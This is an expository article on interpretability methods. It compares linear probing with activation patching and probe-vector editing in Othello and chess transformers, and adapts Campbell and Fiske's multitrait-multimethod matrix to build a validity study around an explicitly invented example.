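# Comparing probing and patching results across features: convergent and discriminant validity in board-game models

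## Board-game models, the features in them, and the two ways of testing for a feature

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by looking at its activations, the numbers it produces internally between input and output. Much of this research is about features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the situation behind it, that a researcher claims the network represents. Researchers commonly test for a feature in two ways. In probing, they train a small separate classifier to read the feature from the activations. In an intervention, they change the activations during a run and check whether the output changes to match. Many studies report both results, but it is not obvious how much the second adds to the first, or what to conclude about a feature that has been tested in only one way.

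Networks trained on Othello or chess moves are good for comparing probing and patching results because a short program can replay the moves and compute exactly what is on every square and which moves are legal. For language models, there is no agreed list of what the model should represent at a given word.

### The game

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board. Columns run from a to h, left to right, and rows from 1 to 8, top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that it flanks at least one opposing disc. A disc flanks opposing discs when an unbroken line of them, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between it and another disc of its own colour. After the move, all flanked discs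 flip to the player's colour. Players take turns, except that a player who cannot flank anything passes.

The Federation's sample game opens with Black at c4. The white disc on d4 then lies between black discs on c4 and e4, so it turns black. White can answer at c3, c5 or e3, and chooses c3, which flanks d4 along the diagonal to e5 and turns it white again. The table tracks the six squares involved. Its labels "mine" and "yours" come from a second way of labelling discs, explained below.

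| Square | Start (Black to move) | After c4 (White to move) | After c3 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | empty | empty | white, yours |
| c4 | empty | black, yours | black, mine |
| d4 | white, yours | black, yours | white, yours |
| d5 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine |
| e4 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine |
| e5 | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours |

The record of this game so far is "c4 c3". The square d4 does not appear in it, although the disc there has changed colour twice.

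### OthelloGPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, only on such records, which contain no boards or rules. The network, called OthelloGPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to (the four centre squares are full from the start). Given the opening moves of a game, it outputs a probability for each of the 60 squares as the next move. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and works with vectors of 512 numbers. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, put its size at 25.3 million parameters.

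Li and colleagues trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Later studies have mostly used the synthetic version. Random play simplifies things a good deal, because there is no strategy to learn. As Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe it, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. After c4, the ideal output is one third each on c3, c5 and e3 and zero everywhere else. Memorised games cannot account for this ability. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible openings, and it still almost always predicted legal moves. (They name the squares differently, so their openings are C5, D6, E3 and F4, where standard notation has c4, d3, e6 and f5.)

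Chess offers the same advantage on a larger scale. A sequence of moves determines one exact position, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses this fact in a benchmark of ten million games.

Most of the tests below act on one part of the transformer, the residual stream. This is the running vector that the network keeps for each position in the sequence, here for each move. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The embedding is a learned list of numbers that stands for a token such as c4. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its own result back, in two steps:

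x_mid = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier moves. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream vector into 60 scores, one per square. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so if the network tracks what stands on d4, that information has to be in the stream at some position.

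### Board state and the two senses of "legal"

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks trained on several Othello variants, describes a game as a triple (B₀, V, U). B₀ is the starting board. The update rule U takes a move and a board and returns the next board. The validation rule V takes a board and returns the set of legal next moves. The board state, meaning what occupies each square at a given moment, is the result of starting from B₀ and applying U once per move. Applying V to that board state gives the legal next moves. Training rewards the network directly for the legal next moves but gives it no signal about the board state.

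There are two ways to label the board state. Absolute labels are black, white and empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used relative labels instead: "mine" for a disc that belongs to the player about to move, "yours" for one that belongs to the opponent, and "empty". A disc's relative label depends on whose turn it is as well as its colour. In the table, e5 stays white throughout and its relative label alternates, while d4 changes colour twice and is "yours" all along. The legal next moves also depend on whose turn it is (after c4, Black could play e6, f5 or f6 if allowed to go again), so the 64 relative labels are enough to work them out, and the 64 absolute labels are not. A researcher who wants the relative labels has to replay the game. The game records that Cao and colleagues use don't show passes,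 so counting moves can give the wrong player.

The legality of the played move is a different feature from the legal next moves, and the shared word "legal" makes them easy to confuse. The legal next moves are a set of squares, and they concern what may come next. The legality of the played move is a single yes or no about the token just entered. Cao and colleagues study it by taking a real game, keeping all the moves up to some point, and replacing the next one with an illegal move, so that only one token differs. They sort violations by the rule broken. After c4, a White move to d4 lands on an occupied square. A move to a1 flanks nothing. A move to f5 would have been legal if it were Black's turn. (That last kind also flanks nothing for White, so Cao and colleagues treat turn violations as a subclass of flanking violations.)

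The two features are connected, since a played move is legal exactly when it was in the set of legal next moves one step earlier. But the network learned to predict the legal next moves, while the legality of the played move never varied in training because every move in the training games was legal.

### Reading a feature with a linear probe

A linear probe for one square computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

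where x is the 512-number residual vector after some chosen layer, and W is a table of weights with one row of 512 for each label: mine, yours, empty. Multiplying a row by x gives a score for its label. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. The researcher runs many games through the network, takes the true labels from a replay program, and adjusts W until the probabilities fit. The network itself stays frozen. Covering the whole board takes 64 such tables per layer.

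The choice of token position also matters. In Othello each move is one token, so the vector at that token is the natural one to read. Chess moves can take two or three tokens, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains its chess probes only at the token that completes a move.

Researchers score a probe on held-out games, which are not used to fit W. Nanda and colleagues held out 1,000 games for this. High accuracy on these games shows that one fixed weighted sum also recovers the feature in new games, so the vector at that layer carries the information in a simple form. Later layers could use information in this form, since every transformer layer begins by taking linear combinations of the residual stream, but probe accuracy does not show whether they do.

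A probe's accuracy is evidence that a network tracks the game only if it exceeds a suitable baseline. One baseline is a probe trained on an untrained network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that classifiers can decode a lot even from a network with random weights. Li and colleagues found that probes on an untrained copy of OthelloGPT did better than always guessing "empty", presumably because even a random network preserves some information about which moves occurred. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a different baseline for Othello probes, which is how much of the board one can predict from where players placed discs, without computing any flips.

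Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used absolute labels and got poor accuracy from linear probes. They got good accuracy from nonlinear probes, which replace W with a small two-layer network, and concluded that the representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues took the same network, switched to relative labels, and found that linear probes worked nearly perfectly. The earlier linear probes had done badly because their labels described a slightly wrong feature.

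### Changing a feature: swaps and edits

Activation patching, in the sense of Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is a swap between two runs. The researcher overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then lets the network finish. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out one common version as three runs:

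1. Run the network on a clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, which differs in some key respect, and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, with one chosen activation replaced by its saved clean value.

The effect of the patch is the difference in output between the patched run and the corrupted run. If the patch restores the clean behaviour, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run instead tests whether the activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different experiments and can give different results.

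A swap carries over every difference between the two inputs that the chosen activation encodes. In Othello, that is usually more differences than the experimenter wants. Suppose White answers c4 with c5 instead of c3. The two records differ in one token, but the resulting boards differ on four squares (c3, c5, d4 and d5). Swapping the final residual vector therefore cannot isolate any one of them.

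Probe-vector editing is more selective. The researcher takes a row w from a trained probe, for instance the "mine" row for d4, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream:

x' = x + a·w

The number a sets the strength of the push, and a negative a subtracts the direction. In the earlier position after c4, with White to move, an edit might change d4 from yours to mine. On the edited board, White could no longer play c3, could still play c5 and e3, and could now also play b4, d6 and f4. If the network relies on w for the state of d4, probability should fall on c3 and rise on the three new squares. To score an edit, researchers take the network's top N squares, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board (five here), and count the illegal squares included and the legal squares left out. The same count without any edit is the null baseline. No legal game reaches the edited board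 in this example, but the test can still use it, as half of the 2,000 cases in Li and colleagues' benchmark are unreachable boards.

Editing a single layer usually isn't enough, because later layers can still use information that the edit left unchanged. Nanda and colleagues add the vector at several layers, and Chawla and colleagues add it at all eight. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes the general point that a single layer is useful for reading a representation, but controlling the representation may take several.

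Li and colleagues' original edit was similar. They used gradient descent to move x in small steps that reduced the error between their nonlinear probe's output and the board they wanted. With a linear probe, each step would add a multiple of the wanted label's row of W and subtract multiples of the other two rows.

Most of the "patching" evidence on board-game models comes from probe-vector editing, if we count this gradient version. The clearest cases of activation patching proper come from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) swapped activations between pairs of similar positions in the network of the chess engine Leela, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued that work. But Leela's network receives the board as input, so there is no hidden board state to discover.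 The feature studied was instead the best move two turns ahead. Singh and colleagues used a third kind of intervention, ablation, on OthelloGPT, setting chosen neurons to zero.

An edit gets its direction from the probe, so a probe result and an editing result on the same feature are not fully independent, and they support each other less than independent results would. A swap avoids this dependence because it doesn't need a probe.

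Probing tests whether information is present in the activations, and intervention tests whether the network uses it. Belinkov attributes this difference to how probes are trained. The probe is fitted after the network's training has ended, and the fitting doesn't involve the network's own task. The review describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a linguistic property had the same value in every training example, so representing it could not help the model with its task. A probe could still learn to predict the property. In OthelloGPT, the legality of the played move is the same kind of feature, since it has the same value throughout the training data.

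## Convergent and discriminant validity: the reasoning behind the matrix

A probe and an edit may both succeed on the state of d4, but their agreement is weak evidence if both tests would have succeeded on almost any feature. Psychologists met the same problem in personality testing. Two measures of sociability may agree because both measure sociability, or because both are questionnaires and some people agree with whatever statement they see. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a table of correlations that helps to tell these explanations apart.

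Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a "trait-method unit". The trait is the characteristic the psychologist wants to measure, and the method is the procedure, such as a questionnaire or ratings by colleagues. Both affect the scores, so two tests that use the same method can give similar scores even if the traits are unrelated. This similarity is called shared-method variance. A classic case is the halo effect, where a rater's general impression of someone influences every rating. Campbell and Fiske cite ratings of teachers, discussed in 1920, in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. It is hard to believe that the two traits were so closely related in the teachers themselves.

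### The entries and the criteria

A multitrait-multimethod matrix covers at least two traits and two methods, and the researcher applies every method to every trait in the same group of people. Each entry is a correlation between two sets of scores. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relation. There are four kinds of entry:

- Same trait, same method: how well a test agrees with a repeat of itself, which is its reliability.
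- Same trait, different methods: for instance, sociability by questionnaire and sociability by colleagues' ratings.
- Different traits, same method: for instance, sociability and diligence, both by questionnaire.
- Different traits, different methods: for instance, sociability by questionnaire and diligence by colleagues' ratings.

Campbell and Fiske judge a matrix by four criteria:

1. Correlations between different methods for the same trait should be clearly above zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing.
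2. Each of these should be higher than the correlations of the same two measures with measures that share neither their trait nor their method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits that come from the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. If sociability goes with cheerfulness more than with diligence in questionnaires, it should do so in ratings too.

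Meeting criterion 1 is evidence of convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring the same trait give similar results. The other criteria concern discriminant validity, which means that the measures also distinguish this trait from others. If a test meant to measure social intelligence correlates as strongly with vocabulary tests as with other tests of social intelligence, the results don't show that social intelligence is a separate trait.

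The criteria are not equally strict. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed criterion 2, even though it sounds too obvious to state. In their summary, they say only that criterion 3 should "ideally" hold, and most of the measures in their own made-up example do not meet it.

### A worked example

If researchers measure two traits, sociability and diligence, by two methods, questionnaires and colleagues' ratings, they get four measures and six correlations between different measures. The table shows two invented cases and leaves out the reliabilities.

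| Pair of measures | What they share | Weak method effects | Strong method effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability by questionnaire, sociability by ratings | trait | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Diligence by questionnaire, diligence by ratings | trait | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sociability and diligence, both by questionnaire | method | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Sociability and diligence, both by ratings | method | 0.24 | 0.59 |
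| Sociability by questionnaire, diligence by ratings | neither | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Diligence by questionnaire, sociability by ratings | neither | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With weak method effects, both same-trait correlations (0.49 and 0.36) exceed every value below them, so the matrix meets the first three criteria. Criterion 4 can't be applied here because two traits form only one pair, and a pattern needs at least three traits.

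With strong method effects, the same-trait correlations are unchanged, but the same-method correlations are higher. People's questionnaire scores for sociability correlate more strongly with their questionnaire scores for diligence (0.54) than with their colleagues' ratings of their sociability (0.49), so the matrix fails criterion 3. A researcher who reported only the top two rows could not tell the two cases apart.

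A simple model generates these numbers. Let

score = a·trait + m·method + noise

where the scores, traits and methods all have variance 1, the traits correlate with each other at ρ, and everything else is independent. Then the expected correlations are

same trait, different methods: a²

different traits, same method: a₁a₂ρ + m²

different traits, different methods: a₁a₂ρ

The table uses a = 0.7 for sociability, a = 0.6 for diligence and ρ = 1/3. Only m² differs between the cases. It is 0.05 for questionnaires and 0.10 for ratings in the first case, and 0.40 and 0.45 in the second. Subtracting the third line of the model from the second gives m² (for questionnaires in the second case, 0.54 − 0.14 = 0.40). Campbell and Fiske gauge method variance by the same subtraction, assuming that the tests are about equally reliable.

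In the model, the two methods are unrelated. If they overlap, for example because both rely on self-report, the overlap raises every correlation between them, including the same-trait ones. A high same-trait correlation is then weak evidence by itself that the methods measure the same trait. The better evidence is how much it exceeds the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, since the overlap raises those too.

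One of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske reprint covers knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, tested with verbal and pictorial questions. The correlations are 0.61 and 0.51 for the same trait, 0.63 and 0.64 for the same method, and 0.49 and 0.45 when both differ. So the matrix meets criterion 2, though only narrowly for electrical facts, and fails criterion 3. The last two correlations could be high because of general technical competence, or because of things that both kinds of question have in common, such as the multiple-choice format. A matrix this small can't distinguish between these explanations, and Campbell and Fiske recommend adding methods and traits that differ more.

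Complete matrices were rare in 1959. Most studies reported either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one method, and either can mislead. In a study of attitudes to authority, an interview measure of people's attitude to their boss correlated at −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitude. On their own, the interviews would have looked like good evidence for a general attitude to authority, because they gave a correlation of 0.64 between people's attitudes to their father and to their boss.

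Agreement between two clearly distinct methods is a satisfactory minimum for convergence. Researchers can establish discrimination only relative to the other traits in the matrix, because no study can show that a trait differs from every other trait.

### From traits to features

In interpretability, the traits are features of the network's input. If the features are board state and the legality of the played move, and the methods are probing and intervention, the matrix has the same kinds of entry as before. Retraining a board-state probe on other games tests its reliability. Probing and editing the state of d4 applies different methods to the same feature, which is a convergent comparison. Probing for board state and for move legality applies the same method to different features. If both probes succeed, one possible reason is representational richness, meaning that activations with hundreds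 of dimensions make many features decodable whether or not the network uses them. This is a form of shared-method variance. A study that probes and edits only the board state produces the first of the two fragments, one trait by two methods.

The methods also have to be independent enough, and Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. They describe reliability as agreement between very similar procedures and validity as agreement between very different ones, with most pairs of tests somewhere in between. Their largest example falls short on independence because staff rated trainee psychologists after seeing the trainees' ratings of themselves and their teammates. On assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated at 0.46. The staff's access to the earlier ratings is one likely reason for the higher correlation, though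 staff and teammates also shared an outside view of the trainee. A probe-vector edit depends on its probe in a similar way, but less completely, because the edit can fail even when the probe is accurate.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating interpretability claims, has already proposed a matrix of this kind. It deals mainly with circuits. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out some task in the network. In the proposal each circuit takes the place of a trait, and each procedure for finding circuits is a method. For an entry, the researcher can correlate the importance scores that two procedures give to the components, or calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of components they select:

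J(A, B) = (components in both A and B) / (components in A or B)

In one worked example, activation patching selects 26 heads and inspecting the network's weights selects 24. They have 20 in common, so J = 20/30, or about 0.67. The project's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* suggests 0.5 as a pass mark for small circuits and requires the two methods to come from different families of evidence, so two kinds of ablation would not count. It also reports a real case, subject–verb agreement in a language model, where weight analysis and a patching-based method selected circuits with almost no overlap.

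The project's measurement-validity page then requires a strict ordering:

same circuit, different methods > different circuits, same method > different circuits, different methods

This is stricter than the 1959 criteria. The first inequality makes criterion 3 a requirement rather than an ideal. The second has no counterpart in Campbell and Fiske, and requiring it seems a mistake. In the model above, the two kinds of correlation differ by m². If a method adds no variance of its own, m² is zero, the correlations are equal, and the strict ordering fails. Campbell and Fiske would welcome that result, and in one of their examples they give self-ratings credit for having almost no method factor.

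Mechanistic Validity is not consistent about this either. Its *Construct Validity* page states a weaker condition with only one inequality. The formula compares same-circuit agreement with correlations that share neither circuit nor method (criterion 2), but the sentence explaining it refers to different circuits measured by the same method (criterion 3). Researchers using the framework should say which comparison they mean, since the mechanical and electrical matrix passes one and fails the other.

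### What takes the place of people

Psychologists calculate their correlations over people. Each person gets a score on every test, and the correlation measures whether people who score high on one test also score high on another. For circuits, components can take the place of people, because both methods score the same heads. For features, it is less clear what should take their place. A board-state probe yields an accuracy and an edit yields a count of errors, but a correlation can't be calculated from one pair of numbers. The researcher needs many cases in which both can vary.

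Separately trained networks are the closest equivalent to people. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used 53 language models in this way, with 56 benchmarks, and found strong method effects. A shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared concept in predicting how well two benchmarks would correlate (0.275 against 0.138). The equivalent for OthelloGPT would be dozens of networks trained from different random seeds, because a handful is too few. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared probe quality with the effect of ablation in three language models. Ablation changed behaviour only in the model with the best probe (0.778, against 0.632 and 0.710), by 4.8 percentage points, and the paper explicitly avoids generalising a number from three cases.

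Layers are easier to obtain, since one network has several, but OthelloGPT has only eight, and each passes most of its contents to the next. Information also moves around as the network runs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the early layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions changed the count, although probes there did poorly. In the final layers, probes at the same positions exceeded 90% accuracy, but swapping no longer changed anything. Probe accuracy and the effect of swapping would therefore tend to correlate negatively across layers, even in a network that represents and uses the count.

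The 64 squares offer more cases, but they differ in ways that have little to do with how the network uses the board. For example, a disc in a corner can never flip, so its state is easy to work out from the moves. Game positions are the most plentiful unit, and a researcher can run every test on the same ones. But some positions are probably harder than others for any method and any feature, which would raise all the correlations together, like the ambiguous general factor in the mechanical and electrical data.

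A narrow range of scores is also a problem for every one of these units. A correlation measures whether two results vary together, not whether both succeed. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes read the board almost perfectly, so their accuracy has little room to vary. If the edits worked equally well everywhere, the correlation would be near zero or undefined even though the two methods agreed completely. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range depresses correlations, but they treat it as a defect of the sample, whereas it is normal in a network that has learned its task well.

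For board-game models, it therefore seems better to make the 1959 matrix's comparisons without computing correlations. A researcher can check whether each method beats its null baseline on a feature, and whether the evidence is weaker where the claim implies it should be. This gives up the matrix's simple arithmetic, and because no single number measures agreement, the researcher has to state what "agreement" means each time.

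### Presence and use

The analogy is also weak because probing and intervention measure two different things, whether a feature is present and whether the model uses it. Their results can therefore differ without either method being at fault, whereas if two questionnaires on sociability disagree, something is wrong with at least one of them or with the concept of sociability. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to the same gap between presence and use in brains. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

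Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations when two methods fail to converge: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. With probing and intervention, a fourth is possible: both methods work, but the network holds information it does not use.

Even when a network uses a feature, the two methods can favour different directions in its activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting truthfulness or sentiment in language models with directions for steering the models towards them. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best. Under standard assumptions, the ideal probe direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the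 concept, and Σ is the covariance of activations within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, which would otherwise make the concept harder to detect. Steering does not need this correction, and worked best closer to Δμ. Editing activations along a probe's direction might therefore have little effect even when the network relies on the feature.

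Different interventions can also give conflicting results. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, found that moving activations along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, while activation patching had a clear effect at particular layers. A matrix should therefore list patching and probe-direction edits as separate methods.

The best reply to the objection about presence and use is that researchers claim both, for example that OthelloGPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves. If that claim is true, a probe should succeed and a suitable intervention should change the moves. The two tests check different consequences of the same claim, so it is reasonable to expect them to agree. Campbell and Fiske consider a similar complaint. One of their matrices compares how people behave in groups with the dialogue they invent for pictures of groups,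 and a specialist might object that imagined and actual behaviour need not match. They answer that their method doesn't require a match, only that researchers have labelled the measures according to the correlations they expect. With a different theory, other cells could count as the convergent ones.

This reply seems right, but it makes the interpretation of the matrix depend on the wording of the claim. A failed edit is no evidence against a claim that the board state is merely present in the activations, but it does count against a claim that the network uses the board state, to the extent that the edit was a good one. Researchers therefore have to state their claim before they see the results. Otherwise, they can explain away any disagreement by saying that the board state is present but unused.

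A recent revision of the framework accommodates both kinds of question. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, estimate the correlations with measurement error removed and add formal significance tests for the criteria. They also treat traits and methods as equal dimensions of the table, whereas earlier users often treated method differences as noise. In their main example the second dimension is the school subject, and a pupil's interest in physics can differ from the same pupil's interest in biology without either score being wrong. Presence and use could likewise be treated as two things worth knowing about each feature. The statistics are harder to apply here, because the example draws on 18,047 pupils and several questions for each trait in each subject, and nobody is likely to have nearly that many trained Othello networks.

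## How to build a matrix of methods and features

Comparing a probe with an intervention involves many small choices, such as which layer to edit and what baseline to use, and most of them can change how closely the two methods appear to agree. In the six steps below, the researcher settles as many of these choices as possible before measuring anything. The example is an invented study, with made-up numbers, of an eight-layer transformer that has learned to predict legal moves from random Othello games.

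### 1. Write the claim and the result it predicts in every cell

The invented study tests the claim that the network represents the board state, in relative labels, and uses it to choose legal moves. If the claim is true, both probing and interventions should clearly beat their null baselines on the board state. The researcher also writes down where the claim predicts little or no effect. For example, changing a feature that doesn't affect which moves are legal should not change the network's moves. Numerical predictions are best, because the meaning of "high" is easy to stretch after seeing the results.

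The predictions should allow for intermediate outcomes. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In this task, the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some components of the activations responded to particular names, and Munigety listed three possible results of ablating them: the model loses its preference for the right name, the preference weakens, or nothing happens. Ablation weakened the preference by 0.7 logits (the raw scores before softmax), from an average of about 3.7, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts after fifteen components were removed at once. A researcher choosing only between "works" and "doesn't work" could have defended either verdict. As a further precaution, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, drafted two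 abstracts before the main experiment, one for each direction the result could take.

### 2. Choose four kinds of feature

The matrix needs a target feature, a closely related one, an unrelated one and a control with no meaning. In the invented study they are:

- **Board state:** what stands on a given square.
- **Flipped discs:** whether the last move flipped the disc on that square. Nanda and colleagues found that they could both read and edit this feature in OthelloGPT.
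- **Opening:** which of the four possible squares Black played first. The network needs this move to work out the board, but once the board and the player to move are known, the opening makes no difference to which moves are legal.
- **Coin:** a label with no meaning. The researcher tosses a coin once for every possible pair of last two moves, and labels each position heads or tails accordingly. Because the coins stay fixed, a probe can memorise some of them and beat 50% on new games.

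All Othello features are at least slightly related because they come from the same moves. Early in a game, much of the board can be predicted from the opening, so the study uses only positions after move 20. The researcher can check how strongly two features correlate by comparing their labels in the replay program, without using the network.

The closely related feature is the hardest to choose and probably the most informative, because it is the one a method is most likely to measure by mistake. In an example from Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias in language models, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A matrix that compared bias only with a feature such as summarisation might not have shown this.

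### 3. Choose methods that fail in different ways

A probe-vector edit takes its direction from a probe, so the two should not count as independent methods. If the probe has learned to read something that only correlates with the board state, the edit changes that instead. We also learn very little by using the same probe to check whether the edit worked.

A researcher can judge how independent two methods are by listing what each assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, do this for several methods. Activation patching assumes that the chosen components cover all the relevant pathways, that the patch does not activate normally dormant pathways, and that the outcome measure reflects the property being studied. Probing combined with ablation assumes that the information sits in a small part of the activations, that ablation removes all of it, and that changes in behaviour reflect the concept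 being studied. The two lists overlap only in their last items, which both concern the outcome measure. So if a researcher scores edits and patches by the same count of legal moves, a flaw in that count affects both. Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions, although six discussed them in part.

The number of sites a method changes at once also matters. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared patching two sites together with patching one at a time in 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the model's wiring was more than ten times as visible under joint patching. Othello edits usually cover several layers, so a single-layer patch could give different results for this reason alone.

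The invented study uses a linear probe, probe-vector editing and activation patching. To patch the board state, the researcher pairs games of equal length that end in different boards, copies the residual vector at the last move from the first game into the second, and scores the output against the first game's legal moves. For the opening and the coin, both games in a pair reach the same board by different moves, so the swap should change nothing. The researcher fits the editing probe and the reading probe on different halves of the training games. This removes chance errors the probes would otherwise share, but not errors that any linear probe would make.

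### 4. Fix the model, layer, token position and test games

If one method uses layer 4 and late-game positions while another uses layer 6 and openings, a difference between their results could come from the method, the layer or the positions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because of their methods.

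In the invented study, the probe reads the residual stream after layer 5, at the token of the last move. Edits act on the same token at layers 3 to 5, and patches act on it after layer 5. All methods use the same 1,000 held-out games, with one position per game, taken between moves 20 and 40. The researcher chooses the layers on a separate set of games, because picking each method's best layer on the test games would inflate every score, especially the noisiest method's.

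Patching also requires choosing a second input. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the embeddings of key tokens or by replacing those tokens with similar ones. On a factual recall task, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, and in indirect object identification the two methods identified different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement, because noise can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. In Othello, replacing an early move can make later ones illegal, so the researcher has to check the whole game. Nanda and colleagues did this when they built pairs of games to study how the network tracks empty squares.

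### 5. Put the scores on a common scale

Probes yield accuracies and edits yield error counts. Two formulas put them on the same scale:

probe score = (accuracy − null) / (ceiling − null)

intervention score = 1 − errors / null errors

Each score is 0 if the method matches its null baseline, 1 if it is perfect, and negative if it does worse than the null. The second formula is the first with zero errors as the ceiling. Zhang and Nanda scale patching effects the same way, with the corrupted run as the null and the clean run as the ceiling.

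In the invented study, the board-state probe's accuracy is 96% and its null accuracy is 72%, so it scores 24/28, or 0.86. Without the edit, the network's top moves contain 2.5 errors on average when scored against the edited board. The edit reduces this to 0.3, so it scores 2.2/2.5, or 0.88.

The choice of null can matter more than the choice of method. For the board state, Nanda and colleagues report a null of about 35% from a probe on a randomly initialised network and one of 61.8% from guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. A probe with 90% accuracy would score 0.85 against the first null and 0.74 against the second. Always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time by Li and colleagues' count, so the 35% null is too easy to beat. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 71–73% on an untrained network, though with absolute labels. The researcher should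 use the strongest null available, the one with the highest accuracy or the lowest error count.

The coin shows why the choice of null matters. Suppose its probe reaches 62% accuracy. Against a null of 50%, it scores 0.24, which looks like a weak but real finding. But a probe on an untrained copy of the network reaches 60% by memorising coins in the same way, and against that null the score is only 0.05.

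The intervention formula doesn't work for features that should have no effect. Changing the opening while keeping the board the same doesn't change the legal moves, so the null error is close to zero and dividing by it gives a meaningless score. In these cells, the invented study instead divides the number of errors the intervention introduces by 2.5, the null error for board-state edits. A score near 0 then means that the moves stayed the same.

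Putting scores on a common scale does not make them equivalent. A probe score of 0.8 and an editing score of 0.8 are both four fifths of the way from the null score to a perfect score, but reaching that level may be much easier with one method than with the other. Comparing scores within a row of the table is therefore safer than comparing them between rows.

### 6. Report uncertainty and reliability

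The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for each score. The researcher draws 1,000 games at random from the 1,000 test games, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The researcher needs to resample whole games rather than single squares, because the squares on one board share a history. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of language models for a similar reason.

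This interval reflects only variation from the choice of test games. Retraining the probes, and ideally the network, shows how much the results also vary between training runs. Extra networks may not take much compute to train, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that edits worked about as well in an Othello network with four layers and one attention head per layer as in the full-sized one.

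Results also vary with the settings the researcher chooses. Psychologists and social scientists study this variation with multiverse analysis, which *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) breaks down into four steps: list the decisions that could have gone differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for all the rest. An editing study might try three ranges of layers, four edit strengths and two ways of finding the direction, for a total of 24 versions.

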